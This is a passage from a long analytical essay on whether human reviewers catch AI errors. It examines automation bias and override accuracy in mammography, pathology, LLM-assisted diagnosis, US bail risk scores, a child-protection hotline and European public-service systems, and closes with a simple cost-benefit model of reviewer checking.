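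The loss depends on which errors the AI makes. With 180 wrong rejections and 20 wrong passes, the same difference in correction rates would mean 18 applicants lose their place. A strict threshold, like the one Solve's researchers chose, tends to produce more wrong rejections than wrong passes. An employer that measured only the overall catch rate would not see the problem, so it should calculate separate catch rates for the two kinds of error.

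Removing the AI label would prevent those ten wrongful rejections in the first example, but 50 others would remain. The doctors' results also suggest that many errors would remain without the label, since many doctors accepted wrong diagnoses that they believed came from a radiologist.

Even with the AI label, the teachers' marks were not too harsh overall. If their remaining gaps from the fair mark were all in the direction of the suggested mark, an equal mix of harsh and lenient errors would have left marks about 0.3 too high on average under the human label and 0.1 too high under the AI label. The AI label brought the average closer to the fair mark, but students whose work deserved an 8 did worse. The experiment used only one suggested mark, 5, so it could not measure how many students such a shift would fail, which depends on how many are close to the pass mark.

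## Does expertise protect against wrong advice? Evidence from medicine

The argument for human review assumes that the reviewer could judge the case well without the AI. Medicine is a fair place to test this argument because reviewers have years of training, and a biopsy or later scan can often show whether the reviewer or the AI was right.

Much of the evidence concerns mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen for cancer. Radiologists look for suspicious areas and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. AI can assist them by marking the image, giving a suspicion score or suggesting a category. With or without AI, radiologists can miss a cancer, which lowers their sensitivity (the share of cancers they flag), or recall a healthy woman, which lowers their specificity (the share of healthy women they clear).

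A single accuracy figure would show little about how well readers detect cancer, because cancer is rare. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women in Germany, and radiologists found cancer in about six of every 1,000. A reader who cleared every woman would be right more than 99 percent of the time but find no cancers.

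Reviewers can also do much better on one measure than on the other. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists check first readings by either an AI or another radiologist. Of the 220 women, 85 had cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. The table counts each breast separately.

| First reading | Number | What the second reader did |
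|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | Corrected 20 |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | Corrected 193 |
| Found a cancer | 316 | Dismissed 13 |
| Cleared a healthy breast | 998 | Raised 55 false alarms |

About three-quarters of the second readers' overrides were right, and accuracy rose from 75 to 83 percent. Nearly all the gain came from removing false alarms. The second readers caught 20 missed cancers but dismissed 13 that the first reader had found. Sossavi and colleagues report that the AI had flagged all 13. They also found that the odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI. The readers' suspicion of the AI seems to have helped them reject its false alarms but also led them to dismiss some of its correct warnings.

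### Wrong suggestions among right ones

The best-known experiment on expertise and automation bias is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

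| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment compared mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones. Nobody read them without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Later papers often describe these results as a fall, for instance from 79.7 to 19.8 percent, which wrongly suggests a before-and-after comparison.

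The gap of 60 points therefore combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. If the inexperienced readers would have read half the mammograms correctly on their own, each effect was about 30 points. If they would have read only a quarter correctly, which is conceivable after five months, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by only five points.

The same gap in the design makes the effect of experience hard to interpret. The very experienced readers may have been better at resisting wrong suggestions, or they may just have been better at reading mammograms. Correct suggestions could have hidden a difference in skill by bringing everyone up to about 80 percent.

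Even so, experience did not fully protect readers from wrong suggestions. The figures imply that, over the 40 mammograms, the very experienced readers were right about 71 percent of the time and the inexperienced readers about 62 percent, while the suggestions alone were right 70 percent of the time. All three groups also rejected nearly one in five of the correct suggestions, so the study shows false overrides as well as automation bias.

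*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI's first ten suggestions served to establish its credibility. The inexperienced readers rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two. Deferring to the AI was sensible given those beliefs, although they were wrong about its accuracy.

### The same scans without AI

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a British study, includes the comparison that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. Ten readers from the national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The researchers chose cases that included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 false alarms it had raised, all real errors rather than planted ones.

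On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The first premise held, since the readers could find most of these cancers on their own, but the second, that they would still judge well after seeing the AI's recommendation, did not.

Readers' specificity on the AI's false alarms rose from 21 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it. This is surprising because the AI had marked something suspicious on the scans of all these healthy women. The reason may be that the AI marked any area with a score of at least 10 out of 100, and a low score can reassure a reader even though researchers count the mark as an alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one example with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on this scan when working alone,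 but only two did with the AI.

The order of the readings could also explain both changes. Every reader worked without AI first, and readers who had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round would miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. Eye-tracking gives modest support to the explanation that the AI caused the changes. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it.

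Experience gave clearer protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the walls of arteries, on brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. With nine readers split into three groups, the difference could easily reflect a few individuals.

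An older result on missed disease points the other way. Before today's AI, some radiologists used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study by Povyakalo and colleagues in which the software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. Perhaps the best readers did worse with the software because they would otherwise have found the cancers it left unmarked.

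### Pathologists who mostly kept their answers

Experts do not always defer to AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this first without AI, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Laboratories need such estimates because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum for one type of test.

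In 560 assisted estimates, participants crossed to the AI's side of that line only 67 times, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 wrong changes as an automation bias rate of 7 percent, and conclude that participants were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment.

Like the switching rates in the aircraft experiment, the 7 percent is a share of all consultations, including those in which the AI was right, so it is less reassuring than it looks beside the mammography results. If the AI was on the wrong side of the line in a quarter of the readings, for example, the 38 harmful switches would be 27 percent of those readings. No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 may have been ordinary inconsistency, as in the lung cancer trial.

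More switches did harm than good, yet participants' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12 when they had the AI. Both can happen because an estimate can move closer to the truth but cross a cut-off. Suppose the real figure is 26 percent, the pathologist first says 60, the AI says 20, and she settles on 24. Her error falls from 34 points to two, but her estimate is now on the wrong side of the cut-off. Participants tended to compromise like this, giving their own first estimate a weight of about 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. Most screening decisions depend on a cut-off, so even a small move towards the AI can change the outcome.

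For half of the images, participants worked against a ten-second countdown. Harmful switches were equally common with and without it, at 19 in 280. The average error in those switches was larger with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. With 19 widely varying errors in each group, that difference could easily be chance. The evidence is better that the countdown made participants rely more on the AI in general, since that shift was statistically significant across all the estimates.

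More experienced participants relied on the AI less, but the measure of reliance includes movement towards both good and bad advice. The finding therefore does not show that they were better at spotting the AI's errors.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An expert can give an AI too little weight and still be misled by it. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without an AI's predicted probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did. This supports a version of the first premise, in which the doctor has something to add because she knows things the AI does not.

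The average includes both gains and losses. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident or the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information, and treating the two as independent even though both drew on the same X-ray.

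An example with invented numbers shows how these mistakes combine. Before looking at the X-ray, a radiologist thinks the patient has a 20 percent chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. She then sees a shadow that is four times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. Multiplying the odds by four gives 1 to 1, or a 50 percent chance.

Now the AI reports a warning that is also four times as likely with pneumonia as without it. What she should conclude depends on what the AI responded to:

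- If it responded only to the shadow she has already seen, the warning adds nothing, and she should stay at 50 percent.
- If it responded to independent evidence, she should multiply the odds by four again, which gives 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

Suppose she treats the warning as independent but doesn't fully trust the AI, so she multiplies her odds by two instead of four and gets 2 to 1, or 67 percent. That is too low if the evidence was independent. It is too high if the AI saw only the same shadow, because she has still counted the shadow twice.

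Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone would not make the AI harmful, since a radiologist who gave it too little weight would still gain something. The harm comes from neglecting the overlap between the AI's judgment and the radiologist's own. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would worsen the overshoot in the example. They would need to know which parts overlap, and they cannot learn that from a probability on a screen.

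The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists because most of these conditions have no definitive test. They calculated that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes.

### Doctors with a language model

A language model gives its reasoning along with a diagnosis, so doctors have more to question than when an AI only marks a scan. They can also choose whether to consult it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

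Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors had error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. About 70 percent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3 percent. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the second group. These averages cover all six cases, including the three where both groups had good recommendations. If the groups did equally well on those three, the second group's first-choice diagnosis was still correct in about 62 percent of the cases with wrong advice.

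That is a much higher catch rate than in the mammography experiment, but it includes doctors who never looked at the recommendation. The trial shows that wrong recommendations are worse than right ones, but it had no group without AI, so the harm from wrong recommendations compared with none remains unknown. A simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals suggests there is such harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that incorrect advice pushed their accuracy well below its baseline.

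The doctors in Pakistan were still susceptible to wrong advice after training in AI, but the trial cannot show whether the training helped because every participant had taken it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more direct remedy on 72 doctors, who used ChatGPT-5.1 with errors planted in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who did not see this information. The ratings came from three other language models, which may account for part of the improvement, so the result is weak evidence that doctors can find the errors themselves.

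### Good results in mass screening

MASAI, the largest randomised trial of AI in mammography, assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to screening with AI or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them. In the final results, sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

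The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. There were 82 with AI and 93 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI screening was not appreciably worse. It also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

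These are good reasons to use the AI, but they do not show the catch rate, because the trial compares two complete ways of screening. Radiologists could become worse at finding the cancers the AI misses, and sensitivity would still rise if its marks helped them find a larger number of cancers they would otherwise have overlooked.

In the German study, the AI judged every scan, but radiologists saw its output only if they chose to use a particular viewer. The AI tagged more than half of the scans as normal. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans tagged normal in the group with AI, and 25 among the 107,164 in the group without it. At the second group's rate, the first would have found about 36, so the tag may have led radiologists to miss around 16 cancers.

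The evidence for that loss is weak. The counts are small, and radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use the viewer. Eisemann and colleagues observed that this choice was related to the AI's prediction. For many women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the viewer.

The same system had a second function that probably found far more cancers than the tag led radiologists to miss. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the AI had rated highly suspicious, the system showed an alert suggesting a second look. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The other radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway. After adjustment, the detection rate was 17.6 percent higher in the group with AI than in the group without.

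Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans the AI tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI, and 15 percent fewer women would have been recalled. Human review of those scans found only 20 cancers and led to many unnecessary recalls.

### Why the studies disagree

Wrong advice is far more common in experiments than in real screening. The error rate was 30 percent both in Dratsch and colleagues' main set and in a Milan study, where half of the cases had cancer and the six readers followed the wrong advice about a third of the time. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the Milan researchers say their results show the direction of the effect, not how often it happens in screening. Frequent errors may make participants warier than they would be at work, while a run of correct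 suggestions at the start may make them less wary.

Planted errors also differ from an AI's own mistakes. A researcher can attach a wrong suggestion to an easy case, which a good reader ought to catch. An AI's own mistakes may fall on cases that people also find hard, as they did in the lung cancer trial. A low catch rate is then better evidence about the first premise than about automation bias. Of the mammogram experiments with wrong advice described here, only the British one clearly includes the unaided reading needed to distinguish these two explanations.

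The quality of the AI matters too. The tissue-image AI made substantial errors on about half the images, so its users had good reason to keep their own answers.

The harm to patients depends on how often the AI is wrong and how readers respond. Suppose an AI misses one cancer in every 1,000 women screened, and readers' sensitivity on those cancers drops by 32 percentage points, as in the British study. Readers would then miss cancer in about one additional woman per 3,100 screened. A screening programme would need to weigh these missed cancers against those the AI helps its radiologists find.

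## Are overrides right? Courts, child protection and public services

A biopsy can show that a radiologist was wrong to override an AI, but there is no comparable test when a judge jails a defendant against the recommendation of a risk assessment tool. The defendant is held until trial, so nobody learns whether he would have come to court and committed no new crimes if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

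Most of the evidence comes from bail hearings in the United States, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person before trial and on what terms. Judges can later learn that an override was wrong only if they released someone against a recommendation to detain, because they never find out how a person they detained would have behaved if released.

Even overrides with known outcomes are easy to misread. Suppose a score recommends detaining 100 people, 30 of whom would commit an offence or miss court if released. If a judge releases 50 of them at random, about 35 will do neither, so about 70 percent of her overrides are right. That success rate comes from the score's strict threshold, and the court could have achieved it by loosening the threshold. The third premise of the argument for human review, that overrides are right more often than wrong, can therefore hold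 even if the reviewer has no skill.

Officials may also have aims that the score leaves out. A judge passing sentence may consider punishment as well as the risk of reoffending, so departing from a risk score is not necessarily a mistake. Bail is easier to study because the law usually gives the judge a narrower task, which is to release people unless they are likely to miss court or commit a crime.

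Random assignment solves part of the problem. Researchers can randomly choose the hearings in which the judge sees a score, or use courts that already assign cases to judges more or less at random.

### Kentucky's judges go back to their habits

In June 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a prediction of each defendant's risk and recommended against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. According to The Intercept (2020), Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. More than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016.

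Her study shows that judges increasingly overrode the recommendations, but not whether they were right to. They may have learned where the score went wrong or just returned to old habits. Her evidence on the law's effects also combines several changes, because the law took effect for everyone at once.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated two of those changes. Kentucky judges could already see the risk predictions before June 2011, when the law added a recommendation based on them. High-risk cases got no such recommendation, so Albright used them as a comparison group. In low- and moderate-risk cases, judges decided against requiring money bail about 50 percent more often than the trend in high-risk cases would have predicted.

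Part of that increase may have come from judges who had ignored the predictions until the law required them to look at them. Albright estimates that judges had already used the predictions in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the cases in which they had not, she attributes a 30 to 40 percent increase in lenient decisions near the line between moderate and high risk to the recommendation itself.

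The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows official advice bears only part of the blame if the release goes badly. The European Data Protection Supervisor warned about this same incentive. However, Albright's data end in 2013, before much of the effect had faded.

Elections also seem to change how judges treat recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election in competitive partisan races followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote and returned to normal afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so public scrutiny reduced overrides without noticeably improving decisions.

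### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. The assessment uses nine factors covering the person's age, current charge and criminal history. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a "signature bond", which means release without a deposit. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court gave the judge this recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings.

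In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 of these cases, about 40 percent of those enrolled. They calculated the recommendation in every case, including those where the judge did not see it. The percentages below are calculated from counts in an earlier version of the paper.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
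| Judge's decision matched it | 70% | 76% |
| Judge released when it was for cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Judge required cash bail when it was for release | 15% | 11% |
| Judge required cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

The judge would have agreed with the score in 70 percent of cases without seeing it. A court that kept only an ordinary log would have seen just the second column, and might have concluded that the score determined three-quarters of her decisions. Most of her apparent overrides were also cases where she would have disagreed with the recommendation without seeing it. The share of people who had to pay hardly moved, because the changes in each direction cancelled out.

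To find out whether the score improved decisions, the researchers had to compare mistakes they could not fully count. They could see when a released person was rearrested. They could not see when the judge had required cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it. (Some of those people paid and went free, but that still does not show how they would have behaved on a signature bond.)

To illustrate the solution with invented figures, suppose each group has 1,000 hearings, and let N be the number of people in each group who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups.

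- With the score, the judge releases 740 people. Of these, 190 are rearrested and 550 are not. She has required needless bail from N − 550 people, so her mistakes total 190 + N − 550 = N − 360.
- Without the score, she releases 750 people. Of these, 200 are rearrested and 550 are not. Her mistakes total 200 + N − 550 = N − 350.

When we subtract one total from the other, the unknown number cancels, and we find that the judge makes ten fewer mistakes with the score. We can use this method to tell whether the score changes the number of mistakes, but not how many mistakes the judge makes.

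In Dane County, the judge was about as accurate with the recommendation as without it, with no significant difference whether the researchers counted all mistakes or only one kind. They also separated cases where the recommendation was cash bail from cases where it was release. Seeing the recommendation did not make her departures from it more reliably correct.

An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the score led the judge to make fewer unnecessarily harsh decisions about women and to be stricter with risky men. The 2025 analysis found no significant change in accuracy for either sex.

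Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judge with the score alone, and conclude that the score does worse. Following the score would clearly have imposed needless cash bail on more people, since it recommended cash bail in over a third of cases and the judge required it in about a quarter. But for new crimes, their data show the judge doing better only if a needless cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an offence. If the two mistakes count equally, the result is ambiguous. They also tested Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and its recommendations were similarly harsh.

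Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported on the full trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The recommendations changed decisions modestly. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, for example, 45 percent received a signature bond when the judge saw the score and 58 percent when she did not. Yet 28 percent of people in the group with the score were arrested for a new crime, compared with 27 percent in the group without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

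Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The score was poor at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County, and bail rarely affected what people did. They estimate that only about 5 percent of those arrested would behave differently depending on the judge's decision. If that is right, even perfect overrides would have prevented few crimes, though they could still have spared people needless bail.

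The weak effect on decisions is typical. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### The six judges who beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) is the most direct test of the third premise. It found that 90 percent of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 percent did better. The 2023 working paper reports the same finding and gives the details.

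Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges overrode 18 percent of recommendations. They released 54 percent of defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12 percent of those it recommended releasing.

To avoid rewarding judges for leniency, as in the coin-toss example, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides only because she prefers a higher release rate would do exactly as well as the algorithm on this test. She does better only if she ranks defendants more accurately than the algorithm does.

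Some of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved. They used the fact that cases were assigned to judges almost at random within a given shift, so each judge saw similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a certain risk score, and the misconduct rate among the people they release shows roughly what would happen if the court released everyone below that score. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extrapolated from the trend across judges.

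On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates, an increase of 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than random when they overrode the algorithm. These results come from experienced officials making real decisions, and they are strong evidence against the third premise for most reviewers.

The better judges, about six of the 62, overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested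 for a serious violent offence while on release.

Letting only the six best judges override would be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify them reliably, even with tens of thousands of cases. Years of experience would not identify them either. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but that is a poor basis for deciding who may use discretion.

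The judges also had little chance to learn anything the algorithm had not already taken into account. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. A judge who questioned defendants at length might have better grounds for an override. The study compares the judges' decisions with what the algorithm alone would have decided. All of the judges saw its recommendations, so the study cannot show whether the advice improved their decisions or made them worse.

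Two differences between the studies may explain why these results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where decisions based on the score alone led to more needless bail than the judge's decisions. The Dane County judge was more lenient than the score, which counted in her favor, while Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of leniency. Their algorithm was also highly predictive of misconduct, whereas Dane County's score was not. A court therefore cannot infer from results elsewhere whether its own judges will improve on a score.

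Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, also found little benefit from overriding recommendations to release. Some judges followed these recommendations less than 40 percent of the time and others more than 70 percent. The second group released over three times as many defendants as the first, but the people assigned to them were no more likely to reoffend. This comparison includes everyone assigned to a judge, detained or not, so it avoids the problem of missing outcomes as long as the judges received similar cases.

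### Fairness explanations in a parole experiment

Reviewers might override better if they knew how an AI was biased. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 members of the public to decide whether to grant parole to people with invented profiles based on real criminal records. Participants decided some cases alone, some with a simulated AI recommendation, and some with both a simulated recommendation and a simulated chart of the AI's racial bias.

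They measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which was 58.9 percent of the time without the charts and 56.6 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Exactly half of the recommendations were right, so participants who ignored them would still have agreed with about half of them. By the same calculation as for the coding agent earlier, the AI determined about 18 percent of decisions without the charts and 13 percent with them. Participants' accuracy stayed near 60 percent throughout.

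The paper's main claim is that the charts made decisions fairer. For each participant, the researchers measured the gap in accuracy between Black and White candidates, ignoring its direction, then averaged the gaps. But participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and gaps calculated from fewer decisions are usually larger by chance. The table compares the reported gaps with those that unbiased participants would show if they were right 60 percent of the time.

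| | Decisions | Reported gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | about 27 |
| With recommendations | 16 | 16.7 points | about 19 |
| With recommendations and charts | 32 | 11.1 points | about 14 |

Chance alone would therefore produce a fall about as large as the one reported. Daish and colleagues write that they ran a simulation beforehand and found that the unequal numbers had no significant effect, but that is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. The experiment is not good evidence on whether the charts reduce bias.

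### A child protection hotline with faulty scores

The best evidence that reviewers catch errors on the job comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody reports that a child may be in danger, hotline staff decide whether to send an investigator. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records, for how likely the child is to be removed from home. For a time, a technical fault caused some of the score's inputs to be miscalculated, so staff saw wrong scores for some families and were not told.

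De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff saw on the screen. Staff had changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This was true even of high scores, for which they needed a supervisor's approval to leave a report uninvestigated.

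Nobody planted these errors or told staff that they were in a test. Staff had the means to find the errors because they had heard or read the caller's account and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which the fault had not altered. A score that reflected a history the family did not have would conflict with those records.

These errors were unusually easy to catch because the fault lay in the data fed to the model, and the reviewers had separate access to the correct data. The pathologists in the lung cancer trial had no such advantage, because they looked at the same slides as the model and tended to misread the same ones. The hotline reviewers' success is therefore weak evidence that reviewers would catch mistakes a model makes with correct data.

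Staff may not have noticed that anything was wrong, either. Suppose two families both have a score of 18 on the screen, but the second should have had an 8. The second family's records will tend to look less worrying. A worker who considers both the records and the score will investigate that family less often, even if she never doubts the score. Relying only partly on the score may help the child and the family as much as detecting the fault would. But it would not lead anyone to repair the system, and the wrong score may still influence her decision.

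The researchers judged whether a displayed score was wrong by comparing it with the score the same model should have produced, which is also only a prediction. Overriding a miscalculated score could still leave a child in danger, and if no investigator visits, the county may not find out.

Later work on the same hotline supports the view that staff judgment adds value. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and White children investigated, and that staff reduced it to nine. The smaller gap does not prove that individual decisions were better, because the children's actual risk is unknown.

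### What override rates in public services show

Few agencies use randomisation, so the override rate is usually the only evidence the public has. In several European systems that rate is very low.

| System | What it assesses | Share of results that staff changed |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Risk that a prisoner will reoffend | 3.2% |
| VioGén, Spain | Risk of further violence by a partner or former partner | About 5% |
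| Profiling of unemployed people, Poland | How much help a jobseeker should get | 0.58% |

The RisCanvi figure comes from the newspaper La Vanguardia (2021), the VioGén figure from an external audit by the Eticas Foundation (2022), and the Polish figure from the Panoptykon Foundation's *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). Poland abandoned its system in 2019.

These rates don't show how many errors staff missed, because nobody recorded what they would have decided without the system. Dane County's judge, who had not seen the recommendations, disagreed with 30 percent of them. If Polish job counsellors working alone would have disagreed with the computer even 3 percent of the time, they dropped most of their disagreements once they saw its answer. The counsellors were therefore probably not reviewing cases independently, but this does not show that more overrides would have helped jobseekers.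 Panoptykon attributed the low rate partly to lack of time and to counsellors' fear of having to justify a change to their superiors. The fourth premise fails in both cases.

The VioGén rate has a different explanation, at least in part. Police officers may raise the risk level the system calculates but may not lower it. They can therefore correct an assessment that underestimates the danger to a woman, but they must leave an overestimate unchanged, and the log will show this as agreement. A later attack also does not settle whether the original level was wrong, because the level determines how much protection the police give her.

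Override logs can also miss changes that staff make before the computer calculates the risk. In both Spanish systems, an officer or prison professional answers the questions used in the calculation. If she thinks a case is more serious than the result will suggest, she can answer a doubtful question in the way that gives a higher result. The log will then show that she accepted the computer's result, although she had influenced it.

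Review times are sometimes more informative. In 2023, ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system that the American insurer Cigna used to check whether a patient's tests and treatments were ones it considered acceptable for the diagnosis. When they were not, a company doctor signed the denial. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total.

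Patients then sued Cigna in federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They allege that its doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, although state law required a proper medical review. Cigna disputes the allegations, describes PxDx as a simple sorting tool rather than AI, and says it speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures that patients have already had.

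An average of 1.2 seconds can rule out careful review without a comparison group, which an override rate cannot, because no doctor can read a medical file in that time, however good the system's recommendation is. It does not show how many of the denials were wrong, since some may have been for tests that the policy clearly did not cover.

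## Why checking declines as the AI improves

Reading a file takes effort, and if the AI is nearly always right, that effort rarely changes the decision. Reviewers therefore have a stronger reason to check less as the AI improves, and one who spends only a second or two on a case isn't necessarily careless.

### What a check is worth to the reviewer

Let c be what a check costs the reviewer in time and effort, and e the AI's error rate. If the AI has made an error, checking raises her chance of catching it by g. A catch is worth v to her, perhaps as a bonus, credit from her manager or simple satisfaction. Checking then pays only if:

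**e × g × v > c**

Suppose a check costs a reviewer the equivalent of $1 and raises her chance of catching an error by 50 percentage points. If the AI errs in 10 percent of cases, one check in 20 catches an error she would otherwise miss, so checking is worthwhile only if she values a catch at more than $20. If the AI's error rate falls to 1 percent, only one check in 200 does so, and the threshold rises to $200.

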